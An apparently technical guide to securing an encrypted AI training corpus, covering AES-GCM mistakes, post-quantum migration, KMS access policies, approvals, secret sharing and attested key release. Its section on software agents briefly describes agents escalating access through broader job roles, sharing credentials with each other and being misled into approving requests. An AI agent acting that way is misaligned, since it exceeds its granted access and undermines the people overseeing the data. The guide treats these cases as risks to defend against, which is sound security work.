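Someone who has a stolen shard or an old backup, but not the key, may still be able to decrypt it if the owner made a mistake when encrypting it, or if researchers later break a method that protected its key. Mistakes are the more likely cause today. The owner can correct them for new shards, but that doesn't protect ciphertext that somebody has already copied.

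### Mistakes that weaken AES-256

AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, 10 for 128-bit keys and 14 for 256-bit keys. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that one of the company's models had found a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the attack works on seven-round AES-128 and does not affect AES as companies use it.

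The strength of an AES-256 key depends on how it was generated. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the NIST standard for the most common way of using AES, requires every possible key to be almost equally likely. Passwords don't meet that requirement. Suppose an engineer sends a supplier an archive that the software labels "AES-256 encrypted", protected by a password of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such passwords, and an attacker who can test a billion a second will try them all in about three and a half minutes.

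Poor randomness causes the same problem but is harder to notice. If a program generates its keys from the time in seconds, an attacker who knows the year has only 31.5 million keys to try. Copies of a virtual machine can also generate identical keys if they start from the same saved state. Having the KMS generate the data keys avoids both problems.

Some engineers store a plaintext key beside the data, such as in a configuration file in the same bucket. Envelope encryption also stores a key there, but that key is encrypted. To check for a plaintext key, the owner can restore a backup on a machine that has no access to the KMS or any other key store. If the shards can be decrypted on that machine, the backup contains a usable key.

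### Reusing a nonce

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so software needs a method, called a mode, for encrypting a whole file. The usual choice is AES-GCM, which also adds a tag that reveals whether anyone has changed the ciphertext. Each encryption needs a nonce, a number that isn't secret but that the software must never use twice with the same key.

AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a stream of random-looking bits, which it XORs with the plaintext. If two shards are encrypted with the same key and nonce, they share the same stream. XORing their ciphertexts cancels the stream out, so anyone who knows the text of one shard can work out the text of the other, up to the length of the shorter one. This is a particular danger for training corpora because much of their text may come from public web pages that an attacker can download.

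Dworkin warns that repeating a nonce can destroy the security of AES-GCM "almost entirely". NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) notes that it can also reveal the secret value used to compute the authentication tags. An attacker with that value could alter shards without detection. Günther (2025) states in *AEAD Limits* that software may use each combination of key and nonce only once.

Nonces usually repeat because a program doesn't keep track of which ones have been used. If 100 machines share a data key and each counts its nonces from zero, the first shard from every machine will have the same nonce. A single machine can also repeat nonces if it restarts from an old backup.

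The simplest protection is to give each shard a new data key and use it for only one encryption. If someone corrects the shard later, the software should generate another key. If machines must share a key, each can include its own identifier in the nonce.

The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) suggests AES-GCM-SIV, a mode in which a repeated nonce does less damage, when nobody can guarantee unique nonces. It decrypts almost as fast as AES-GCM and encrypts at about two-thirds the speed, which may be acceptable for a corpus that jobs read far more often than they write. A company that has to use FIPS-validated cryptography should first check whether its validation covers this mode.

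The storage provider handles nonces in server-side encryption. With client-side encryption, they are the dataset owner's concern, especially if the owner's engineers wrote the encryption tools.

### Checking the 1 GB shard against the AES-GCM limits

AES-GCM has one limit for each message, meaning each piece of data encrypted in one operation, and another for each key.

The limit per message is about 69 GB (64 GiB). With the usual 96-bit nonce, 32 bits of each 128-bit block remain for a counter, and each counter value encrypts 16 bytes, which allows 2³² × 16 bytes. A 1 GB shard uses about 1.5% of the available counter values.

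The limit per key is 2³² encryptions (about 4.3 billion) if the software picks nonces at random. At that limit, the chance that any two nonces match is roughly one in 9 billion.

The table applies both limits to the 400 TB corpus from the previous section:

| Method | Encryptions under one key | Size of each | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new key for each shard | 1 | 1 GB | Yes |
| One key for each 20 TB dataset | 20,000 | 1 GB | Yes |
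| One key for the corpus, stored as small files | 4 billion | 100 KB | Yes, at 93% of the limit per key |
| One key for the corpus, encrypted in small pieces | 6.25 billion | 64 KB | No |
| One key for a large archive file | 1 | 100 GB | No |

The 1 GB shard is well within both limits. The problem in the fourth row is the easiest to overlook, because some tools split files into pieces and encrypt each piece separately. An engineer who counts only the 400,000 shards would think the key was far below its limit. Encrypting the small files in the third row once stays within the limit, but encrypting a cleaned version of them under the same key would exceed it.

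Dworkin's 2007 text is still in force. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) describes plans to stop allowing tags shorter than 96 bits and to add a variant that could safely be used for 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key. NIST had not yet written a draft when it published those plans in June, so an owner should design for the current limits.

### Copying ciphertext now to decrypt it later

An attacker can copy ciphertext today and wait for a way to read it. The NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

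Attackers who store stolen encrypted data have little reason to wait for a quantum computer to break AES-256 itself. The best known general quantum method for searching through keys would reduce the work from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which would still take about 10 billion billion years at a trillion steps a second.

Public-key cryptography is much more vulnerable to quantum computers. It lets two parties who have never shared a secret agree on a key, or one party encrypt something that only the other can decrypt. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a public number. A large enough quantum computer could find them quickly and also break the elliptic-curve methods that many websites use. No known quantum computer is powerful enough yet.

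This matters even if AES-256 protects every shard, because a public-key method may protect the AES key. It can do so in two places:

- **In transfer.** A TLS connection normally begins with a public-key exchange that sets up a temporary AES key. Someone who records the whole connection and later breaks the exchange can obtain that key and read everything sent.
- **In storage.** A supplier may encrypt a data key with the developer's RSA public key and send it along with an archive. Anyone who copies both could open the archive after breaking RSA. A data key wrapped with AES-256, which is common in a KMS, doesn't have this weakness.

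Client-side encryption helps protect uploads, because an attacker who breaks the TLS connection gets only an encrypted shard. But if the owner's program gets its data keys from a KMS, those keys usually travel in plaintext inside another TLS connection. The data keys for all 400,000 shards would total about 13 MB. An attacker might struggle to record 400 TB of uploads unnoticed, but could easily store the keys and take the encrypted shards from a backup. The KMS connection should therefore be among the first the owner upgrades.

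### How long the data must stay secret

Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable public-key methods with ones designed to resist quantum computers. To judge how urgently a dataset needs it, the owner can add the years the data must stay secret to the years the migration will take. If the total is longer than the time until attackers can break the old methods, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

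Suppose a developer receives medical notes and has to keep each one secret for 20 years. It starts replacing its key exchange in January 2027 and needs four years to finish. Assume, purely for illustration, that attackers can break the old key exchange from January 2039, 12 years after the migration starts. The migration and secrecy periods total 24 years, twice as long. Notes sent just before the migration ends in January 2031 would need protection until January 2051, but an attacker who had recorded them could read them 12 years before then.

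Finishing the migration in one year instead of four would protect 3.6 TB of notes, because only 1.2 TB would be sent by the old method instead of 4.8 TB. That 1.2 TB would still be exposed, since even notes sent on the first day would become readable eight years too soon. The developer could reduce this exposure by holding back the notes it doesn't urgently need until the new method is working.

Expert-written tasks that lose their value after three years would be safe under the same assumptions, because three plus four years is seven, and the attack would not yet be possible by then. They would not be safe if the attack became possible after five years. Nobody knows the real date, so the calculation is worth repeating with several possible dates.

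### The situation in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

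The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They had reported the findings to the US government, which issued a warning on December 2. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office wrote in the warning that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also published a list of cryptographic methods for operators of classified and military systems to find and remove. It did not say that anyone had broken them, so the list is not a reliable guide to what the AI companies found.

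In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that independent experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. This gives the owner of a training corpus no reason to shut down jobs or re-encrypt shards that AES-256 already protects. Medical notes that have to stay secret until the 2040s are a greater concern, because an attacker can record the encrypted data now and try to decrypt it later.

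A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research that caused some confusion. It concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic reported no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI later clarified that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this research. After assessing Anthropic's reported results, NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

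Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. According to Matishak and Martin, a US executive order from June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to have post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish the transition. Otto instead gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), NIST will soon publish a faster schedule for retiring the older standards.

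Soghoian also warns that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. An owner can limit that risk by first migrating the few connections and keys that protect its longest-lived secrets.

### Making an inventory of algorithms

The NSA's advice begins with an inventory of everything that depends on cryptography. The owner of a corpus can add the algorithms to the list it has already made of copies, keys and identities:

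| Place | What to record | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the KMS | Key-exchange method | First, if they carry plaintext data keys |
| Transfers to and from suppliers | Key-exchange method, and any public-key encryption of the files | First, for data with a long secrecy period |
| Stored data keys and their backups | Whether AES or a public-key method wraps them | Early, if it is a public-key method |
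| Stored shards | Cipher, mode, key length and source of nonces | At once if there is a mistake; otherwise AES-256 can stay |
| HSMs and servers | Signature method that verifies their built-in software | Before buying new ones |

Signatures are usually less urgent to replace than key exchange, because forging one in 2039 won't reveal a file that someone recorded in 2027. Hardware is an exception. The NSA warns that a device's built-in signature checks may be difficult or impossible to update, so a server bought now could keep a weak check for its whole working life.

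### Replacing key exchange and key wrapping

Both ends of a connection have to support the new key exchange, so the owner should ask its cloud provider and suppliers when they will be ready. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies backed a faster transition, including the large cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The owner still needs a date for each service it uses.

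Many systems can combine an established key exchange with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. This is a sensible precaution while researchers are still testing the newer mathematics. After the change, the owner should check which method connections actually use, because two programs that still accept the old method may keep using it. Once every partner is ready, the owner can turn off the old method.

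If a supplier can't upgrade soon, the two companies can exchange a random AES-256 key in person, on a physical device, and use it to encrypt files before sending them. Someone who recorded the transfer and later broke the TLS connection would find only AES-256 ciphertext. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA for systems that can't yet change, but a longer RSA key would add little protection against a large quantum computer.

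For stored data, the owner should find every data key protected by a public-key method and rewrap it with AES-256 or a post-quantum method. The owner must then delete the old wrapped keys, including those in backups. If someone may already have copied the old wrapped keys, the owner should also re-encrypt the shards, as after a leak of a wrapping key. The owner should assume that anyone who copied both the old wrapped keys and the shards will eventually be able to read the data.

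### Keeping the ability to change algorithms

The replacement algorithms may also have to be replaced. In the same research that produced the AES result, Anthropic's model took about 60 hours to find a better attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was evaluating.

Changing algorithms is much easier if all the programs that handle the data use one shared encryption library and every shard is labeled with its algorithm and key version. Engineers can then change the library once and find the old shards by their labels. Without labels, they may have to examine every program that ever wrote to the corpus.

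The label needs protection from tampering, because an attacker who could edit it might make a program use a weaker method. AES-GCM can cover the unencrypted label with its authentication tag, so that decryption fails if someone has changed the label. Programs should also reject any algorithm that isn't on the owner's approved list.

The NSA advises leaving enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. It also helps to rehearse a change of algorithm on one small dataset, measure how long it takes and confirm that a training job can still read the result. Afterward, the owner should use the old algorithm only to read old shards, and remove it from the library once no old shards are left.

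## Granting decryption rights to jobs and people

Once a developer knows who can decrypt its corpus and has divided the corpus among several keys, it can start removing unneeded access. In the earlier example of 53 identities, 40 researchers could submit jobs under one training role, so any of them could run a job that decrypted the whole corpus. The developer should replace that role with narrow grants, each allowing one job or person to decrypt specific data for a limited time.

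### Replacing broad access

Removing a broad role all at once would probably stop jobs that depend on it in ways nobody remembers. It is safer to work in this order:

1. Check the logs to see which datasets each identity used, what it did with the keys and which network it worked from.
2. Ask the teams about rare tasks the logs may have missed.
3. Write a narrow policy for one kind of job and test it on harmless data.
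4. Move one real job to the new policy, then move the others one dataset at a time.
5. Block the old role from decrypting, wait to see what fails, and then delete it.
6. Limit who can change the new rules.

The second step is necessary because AWS's default event history covers only the last 90 days (AWS, 2025). A team that restores a backup once a year might not appear in it.

When a job fails under the new rules, AWS suggests removing the conditions on its access and restoring them one at a time to find the cause. It is best to do this on a test copy, because removing conditions from the live key would bring back the broad access.

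Default settings also grant more than a training job needs, which is usually only permission to decrypt. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, anyone an administrator selects as a user of a new key in the AWS console can encrypt, decrypt, re-encrypt and create data keys with it. Key administrators are allowed to perform every operation whose name begins with certain words, such as "Create" or "Put", so they automatically gain any new operation whose name begins with one of those words.

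### Separating four powers

Reading a corpus requires both access to the stored files and the ability to decrypt them. The table lists these separately from the ability to change a key's rules and the ability to encrypt new data. It assumes client-side encryption.

| Identity | Change the key's rules | Encrypt new data | Decrypt | Read stored files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key administrator | With a second person's approval | No | No | No |
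| Upload job | No | Yes | No | No |
| Backup job | No | No | No | Yes, as ciphertext |
| Training job | No | No | One dataset | One dataset |
| Researcher | No | No | With a temporary grant | With a temporary grant |

The backup job can copy shards without being able to read them, which it couldn't do by downloading files under server-side encryption.

AWS separates encryption from decryption in a similar way for its activity logs. The logging service has permission to create data keys, and the customer gives named people permission to decrypt. Someone who can only encrypt can't read the logs. This separation isn't possible when a customer sets up such a log in an existing bucket that uses Bucket Keys, because AWS then requires permission to decrypt.

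Companies can enforce the separation by keeping keys and data in different cloud accounts or projects. In the centralized model described in Google Cloud's *Separation of duties*, a security team manages the keys in its own project and has restricted access to the projects that hold the data. In the delegated model, keys and data share a project, and the company relies on giving people different roles. AWS recommends starting with keys in the same account as the data unless the company clearly needs to centralize them. A valuable corpus with 20 rarely changed keys probably meets that test, because centralizing them would add little work for the security team and an administrator of the data project would not automatically control the keys.

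Google Cloud warns against giving anyone its Owner role, which allows both administering and using keys. Its security tools can flag any identity that can do both with the same key. This check could still miss a person who has one permission on each of two accounts, so the dataset's owner should also compare the accounts with the staff list.

Some companies write rules that depend on a tag attached to a key, such as "project: translation". This saves them from editing a policy for every new key, but anyone who can change the tags may be able to change who has access. The inventory should list those people as key administrators.

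### A short-lived identity for each job

*Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) describes how automated systems for building and releasing software have relied on unchanging secrets and shared accounts. Sharing an account is also a weakness for training jobs. If 30 jobs use one role, the owner may not be able to tell which job decrypted a shard, and can't withdraw the role from one job without stopping the other 29. The paper proposes using SPIFFE, a standard that gives each program its own identity, independent of the machine it runs on.

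On AWS, a job that takes on a role receives temporary credentials. They last one hour by default, but the company can choose any period from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum. A ten-day job with one-hour credentials would renew them about 240 times, which software can do automatically. A thief who copied the credentials would have at most an hour to use them, but an attacker who controlled the machine could keep collecting new ones until the job ended or someone noticed.

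The program that starts the job can also attach a session policy, which narrows the role's permissions for that job. Suppose the role can read 20 datasets, including the news archive but not the payroll records, and the session policy lists both. The job can read only the news archive, because a session policy can't add a permission that the role lacks. But anyone who can take on the role without a session policy can still read all 20 datasets. Giving each job its own role avoids that risk.

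AWS recommends grants for keys used by a frequently changing set of identities. Each grant must be removed when its job no longer needs it, but a scheduler that crashes may never remove it. A separate program should therefore compare the grants with the list of running jobs, perhaps every hour, and remove any grant whose job is no longer running.

### How encryption context limits a job

The encryption context is a label that the KMS binds to an encrypted data key. A caller must provide the same label to decrypt the key. The label is made of pairs such as "dataset: news-archive", which can be in any order but must match exactly, including capitalization. The label appears in plaintext in the log, so it shouldn't contain names or other sensitive information.

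A policy can also limit which labels each role may use, so that knowing a label is not enough to get a data key. Suppose a job is allowed to use only the label "version: tokenized" and its code tries to open a raw shard. If the code supplies the label "version: raw", the policy blocks the request. If it supplies "version: tokenized", the policy allows the request, but decryption fails because the label doesn't match the one bound to the data key.

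AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* describes conditions on the encryption context as the most effective way to limit what callers can do with its keys. These conditions work only if the owner labels the data correctly. If an upload job labels raw medical notes as "tokenized", every job allowed to read tokenized data can decrypt them. The owner should let each upload job create data keys only with the labels for its own dataset and version.

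A badly written condition can also allow requests that have no label. For example, a request with no labels satisfies the condition "Every label in the request must be on the approved list." The job could then decrypt any data key encrypted without a label under the same wrapping key. To prevent this, the policy has to require the expected label as well as forbid others. AWS now rejects one common form of this mistake when someone tries to save the policy.

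### A complete policy for one job

Suppose training run 118 needs the tokenized version of a news archive, one of 20 datasets, from 9:00 a.m. on March 1 until 9:00 a.m. on March 11, 2027. The developer encrypts shards on its own machines before uploading them. The archive has its own wrapping key, which protects its raw, cleaned and tokenized versions.

| Part of the policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Starting the job | Only the job scheduler may take on run 118's role, after the dataset's owner approves the run. |
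| Credentials | Each set lasts one hour. The scheduler renews them during the run and removes the role's access when the run ends. |
| Stored files | The role may read only the tokenized news shards, and only from the training network. |
| Key operations | The role may decrypt data keys with the news archive's wrapping key. It may not do anything else with that key or use any other key. |
| Label | The KMS refuses the role unless the label is exactly "dataset: news-archive" and "version: tokenized". |
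| Network | The KMS refuses the role if the request comes from outside the training network. |
| Time | The KMS refuses the role before 9:00 a.m. on March 1 and from 9:00 a.m. on March 11. |
| Other identities | The KMS refuses to decrypt with this key for anyone except run 118's role and an emergency role, even if another rule allows it. |
| New data | The upload role may create data keys with this dataset's labels but may not decrypt them. |
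| Changes | Only a deployment system may change the key's rules, including by creating grants, and only after two people approve. |

The label, network and time rules are written as refusals because, on AWS, an explicit refusal overrides any permission, including a grant. If the network rule instead allowed decryption from the training network, another rule could still allow it from anywhere else.

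If a cleaning job also needs the archive, the owner has to add its role to the exceptions and set limits for it. This is extra work, but it keeps a forgotten permission elsewhere in the account from opening the archive.

The policy controls which job can decrypt but doesn't check the code the job runs. A KMS can also require hardware evidence of which software is making the request.

### Testing what the policy refuses

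A successful training run shows that the policy allows enough access, but not whether it allows too much. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend listing actions that each kind of user might attempt, writing down the expected results and comparing them with what actually happens. For run 118, the list might include:

| Request | What should stop it |
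|---|---|
| Run 118 tries to decrypt a data key for the medical notes | It has no permission to use that wrapping key |
| Run 118 asks for a raw news data key with the label "version: raw" | The label rule |
| Run 118 asks for the same key with the label "version: tokenized" | The label doesn't match the one bound to the key |
| Run 118 asks for an unlabeled data key and supplies no label | The label rule |
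| Run 118 tries to download a raw news shard | The rule on stored files |
| Someone uses run 118's credentials on a home network | The network rule |
| Run 118 asks for a data key at 9:01 a.m. on March 11 | The time rule |
| Run 118 tries to give another role access to the key | The rule on key operations |
| A researcher tries to take on run 118's role directly | The rule on starting the job |
| The upload job tries to decrypt a shard it uploaded earlier | The rule on other identities |
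| A key administrator tries to decrypt a news data key | The rule on other identities |
| One administrator tries to change the policy alone | The rule on changes |

Each test request should break only one rule if possible. If a tester uses the wrong label from a home network, the KMS will refuse the request even if the network rule doesn't work. The test with no label needs a data key encrypted without one, because a labeled key would fail to decrypt regardless of the policy. To test the end date without waiting until March, the tester can use a copy of the policy with an earlier date.

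The tester should also confirm that run 118 can decrypt a tokenized news shard, because a policy that refused every request would pass all 12 tests in the table.

Network rules that list internet addresses need testing with both older IPv4 addresses and newer IPv6 ones. AWS warns that a rule covering only IPv4 can wrongly give or deny access when a program starts using IPv6.

Barrett and colleagues recommend running such tests before a change to access rules takes effect. The test environment should have its own credentials and harmless data, so a failed test doesn't expose the real archive.

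### Changes for server-side encryption

If Amazon S3 encrypts the files, the rule that limits requests to the training network has to be on the bucket instead of the key. S3 calls the KMS on the job's behalf from outside the customer's network, so the same rule on the key would block the legitimate job.

The key policy should instead require decryption requests to come through S3. Someone with stolen credentials then can't decrypt data by calling the KMS directly, and the bucket will reject any request they make from outside the training network.

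By default, S3 uses the file's identifier as the label, so the key policy can limit the role to files in the tokenized news folder. Turning on Bucket Keys changes the label, and the key policy can no longer set that limit.

### Temporary access for people

Jobs need training data more regularly than people do, so few people need permanent access. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, nobody has permanent read access to highly sensitive data.

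Suppose a researcher finds garbled text in 12 of the archive's 20,000 tokenized shards. They could request access to those shards for two hours and give the number of the ticket that reports the problem. Once the dataset's owner approves, the system would let the researcher download the 12 files and decrypt tokenized news data. The decryption permission would cover the whole tokenized version, but the researcher couldn't download the other 19,988 shards.

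A ticket number is more useful than a written explanation because software can check it. When Google's support staff access a customer's payment details, they can link the access to a case number, and a program can then check that that customer opened the case. Similarly, a program could compare the shards the researcher opened with those listed in the ticket.

The approver needs to understand the work well enough to notice an odd request, and should be willing to refuse it. A close teammate may understand the request best but find it hardest to refuse. The dataset's owner is often a good choice, as long as they don't report to the person asking.

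Some cloud services can require a second person's approval. AWS (2026) lets customers of its Payment Cryptography service require two or more people to approve the import of a root certificate, which determines which other certificates the service trusts. The requester must give a reason and start again if the approvers refuse or run out of time. This feature covers only a predefined list of operations. For other operations, an owner can put the approval step in the system that grants access.

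Approval also fails if one person can pose as two, as the attacker did at LiteLLM. An administrator who manages employees' accounts might reset an approver's password and use that account to approve their own request. In February 2026, AWS began requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address, with a limit of ten minutes and three attempts. The code should stop an administrator who controls only the login system, but not one who can also read the approver's email.

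### Emergency access

Engineers sometimes need data when nobody can approve the request. For example, corrupted shards might stop a large training run at 2:00 a.m. while the approval system is down. Without an emergency access procedure, the company may be tempted to give several engineers permanent access.

Barrett and colleagues describe "breakglass" access, which bypasses the normal authorization system completely. A training corpus rarely needs an exception that broad. An emergency role can skip the approval step but still be limited to one dataset and one hour, with the KMS recording each use. Its credentials should be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the approval system.

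When someone uses the role, the security team and the dataset's owner should get an alert immediately. The engineer's own team can review how the role was used the next day, as Google's teams often do, because colleagues are likely to notice if someone opened data they didn't need. A central team should also review the alerts, since an attacker may use a different team's access each time.

If engineers often need the emergency role, the normal process usually lacks something they need. For example, if they use the role every week to inspect corrupted shards, the company could build a tool that shows only the damaged lines. The company should also rehearse an emergency occasionally to check that both the role and the alarm work.

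A company can also lose the ability to manage a key. If the key's policy names only one user and someone deletes that user, the company has to ask AWS Support to restore control. Keeping a last-resort administrator account avoids this. One person can hold the account's password and another the device that generates its login codes, so neither can log in alone.

### Splitting a secret so that any two of three people can rebuild it

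A company can split the backup of a wrapping key among several people with Shamir's secret sharing. Each person holds a number called a share. Recovering the key requires a set number of shares, and any fewer reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The company picks a random number, say 5, and uses the formula f(x) = 11 + 5x modulo 17. "Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

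| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 5 = 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 11 + 10 = 21, which leaves 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 + 15 = 26, which leaves 9 | 9 |

The formula describes a straight line, except that the values wrap around at 17. Two points are enough to determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret:

- **Holders 1 and 2** find that the line changes by 4 − 16 = −12 in one step, which equals 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from 16 gives 16 − 5 = 11.
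- **Holders 2 and 3** find that it rises by 9 − 4 = 5 in one step. Going back two steps from 4 gives 4 − 10 = −6, which equals 11 modulo 17.
- **Holders 1 and 3** find that it changes by 9 − 16 = −7 in two steps, which equals 10 modulo 17, or 5 per step. Going back one step from 16 gives 11.

One person alone can't narrow down the possible secrets. Holder 1 knows that the secret plus the random number leaves a remainder of 16, but every secret from 0 to 16 fits. For example, the secret could be 3 if the random number were 13.

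A real system uses a prime number far larger than 17, because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. To require three people instead of two, the company adds an x² term with another random number.

A wrong share produces a wrong secret without any warning. If holder 2 enters 5 instead of 4, holders 1 and 2 recover 10 instead of 11. They should test the rebuilt key on a sample file before relying on it. When a holder leaves the company, making new shares isn't enough if two people still have their old ones, because the old shares still rebuild the same key.

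Secret sharing is different from requiring two approvals to use a key that stays in an HSM:

| | Secret sharing | Two approvals, with the key in an HSM |
|---|---|---|
| What two people get | The key itself | The result of an approved operation |
| Where the key is during use | On the machine that rebuilds it | In the HSM |
| Can they use it again without approval? | Yes, if anyone keeps a copy | No |
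| Does the KMS record later use? | No | Yes |
| Who could get around it? | Any two holders, in private | Someone who can change the approval rules |
| Best use | Recovering a lost key | Approving access to data |

Two approvals are therefore better for routine work. Secret sharing is more useful for disaster recovery, when the HSM that held the key may no longer exist. The holders should rebuild the key on an isolated machine, load it into a new HSM and erase the machine's copy.

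### Limits for software agents

A software agent should have fewer permissions than the person it works for. If a researcher can read six datasets and asks an agent to check the formatting of one, the agent should run under its own identity, with permission to read only that dataset. The agent's access should end when the task does, even if the researcher's continues for months.

Agents can also read data much faster than people. An agent that opens one 1 GB shard per second could read a 20 TB dataset in about five and a half hours. The key policy in the worked example limits which data a role can decrypt, but not how much. If a task needs 5,000 examples, it is safest to copy them to a separate folder and give the agent access only to that folder.

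An agent may be able to gain more access by starting a job under a broader role, so the scheduler should let it use only roles no broader than its own. The same limit should apply to any agents it creates. Agents can also share credentials with each other, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, so their credentials should work only from approved machines and for a short time.

Agents often need to save temporary files. AWS shows how a single policy can let each user decrypt only the data they encrypted, by requiring the encryption label to contain the caller's username. A similar policy could stop agents from reading each other's files, as long as each agent has a distinct name it can't change.

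An agent can help a human approver by checking a request against its ticket, but it shouldn't count as the second person. Someone who misled the requesting agent might be able to mislead the approving agent in the same way.

### When approvals slow research or become routine

Approvals take time from both the people who ask and the people who decide. If 40 researchers each make three requests a week and each request takes an approver five minutes, approvers spend ten hours a week on 120 requests. If each request waits two hours for an answer, researchers spend a total of 240 hours a week waiting, although they can do other work for part of that time.

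The approvals may also give little protection. An approver who sees 120 similar requests a week is likely to stop reading them carefully. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become "rubber stamps" and emergency access can become routine unless the company's culture supports careful review. Researchers who find the process too slow may keep private copies of the data, which would be worse than letting them read it through a controlled system.

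Software can handle most of the routine requests by checking whether the researcher belongs to a project, whether the project may use the dataset, whether the ticket is still open and whether the requested time is short enough. If 110 of the 120 requests pass these checks, the approvers have ten left. Those would take 50 minutes at the same pace, which leaves time to look at them more closely.

Software is much worse at judging whether the project should use medical notes at all, or whether a plausible reason is true. It also can't easily recognize a thief who has taken over a researcher's account and makes the same requests the researcher would. Automatic approval is therefore best for small samples and less sensitive data, where one bad decision does limited harm. A person should approve access to a whole sensitive dataset.

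The company can check whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally sending them test requests with an obvious fault, such as a ticket about a different dataset. If they approve most of these, a third approver is unlikely to help. Sending them fewer requests, or showing them exactly which data each request would decrypt, may help more.

Anyone who can edit the automatic approval rules could approve their own access to every dataset, so changes to those rules need two people's approval, as changes to a key policy do.

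## Releasing keys only to verified hardware and software

The policy for run 118 refuses requests from the wrong role, on the wrong network or outside the approved dates. It can't verify whether the role is running the reviewed training program or an altered copy, and it can't stop the machine's operator from reading shards after the job decrypts them. Attested key release addresses both problems by having the key service send a data key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE), after checking signed evidence from the hardware about the software running there (attestation).

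TEEs differ in how much they isolate. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that Intel SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. A whole virtual machine suits training better because existing software can run in it with few changes. But the owner then has to trust everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system.

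### How a key reaches a TEE

Suppose the developer moves run 118 into a protected virtual machine. The key would reach it as follows:

1. The scheduler starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's software can't read.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware and firmware compute a hash of each component they load. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
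3. The training program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and sends the public key to the key service.
4. The key service replies with a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurements and a hash of the challenge and public key. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
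6. The key service checks the report against its policy.
7. If the report passes, the key service encrypts the data key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the holder of the private key can open it.
8. The program decrypts the shard in protected memory.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old report. Including the public key in the report stops an attacker from substituting their own.

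*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a close variant built for an encrypted add-on to a language model. The verifier required a valid signature, an up-to-date platform, approved software and a matching challenge and key. Before one test, an automatic update changed three entries in the machine's boot menu. The processor was still genuine and fully patched, but the verifier withheld the key because the startup record no longer matched. The surrounding protections added about a quarter of a second to each request.

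The next table compares attested key release with a role that has no such requirement:

| Attempt | Role alone | Role with attested key release |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen credentials on a laptop | Works unless another rule blocks it | Fails, because the laptop can't produce a valid report |
| An engineer adds a few lines that copy each shard | Works | Fails until someone approves the new measurements |
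| The machine's operator copies its memory | Yields plaintext and data keys | Yields ciphertext |
| Someone starts an old version with a known flaw | Works | Fails if the owner has removed that version from the approved list |
| A reviewer approves a harmful program | Works | Works |

Protecting the data from the operator requires client-side encryption, because with server-side encryption the provider handles the plaintext before the TEE receives it. The key policy must also deny every request that lacks attestation. If an emergency role were exempt, its holder could decrypt shards on an ordinary machine.

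### Google's private learning system

The key service can be a weak point, since anyone who can change its policy could send keys to an unprotected machine. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that runs the key service inside a group of TEEs. Google uses the system to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on data from people's phones. An owner could also use secret sharing to divide a key among several key servers.

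Before uploading data, a phone checks that the key service's software and an access policy appear in a public log. The policy contains the full text of the Python program that may process the data, plus hashes of the software that runs it. The phone then encrypts its data, binds it to the policy and uploads it. The key service gives decryption keys only to TEEs that match the policy.

The full text matters because a Python interpreter runs whatever script it receives. If the policy listed only the interpreter's hash, any script could read the data. Outsiders can inspect the published program and rebuild the surrounding software from its source code to confirm the hashes.

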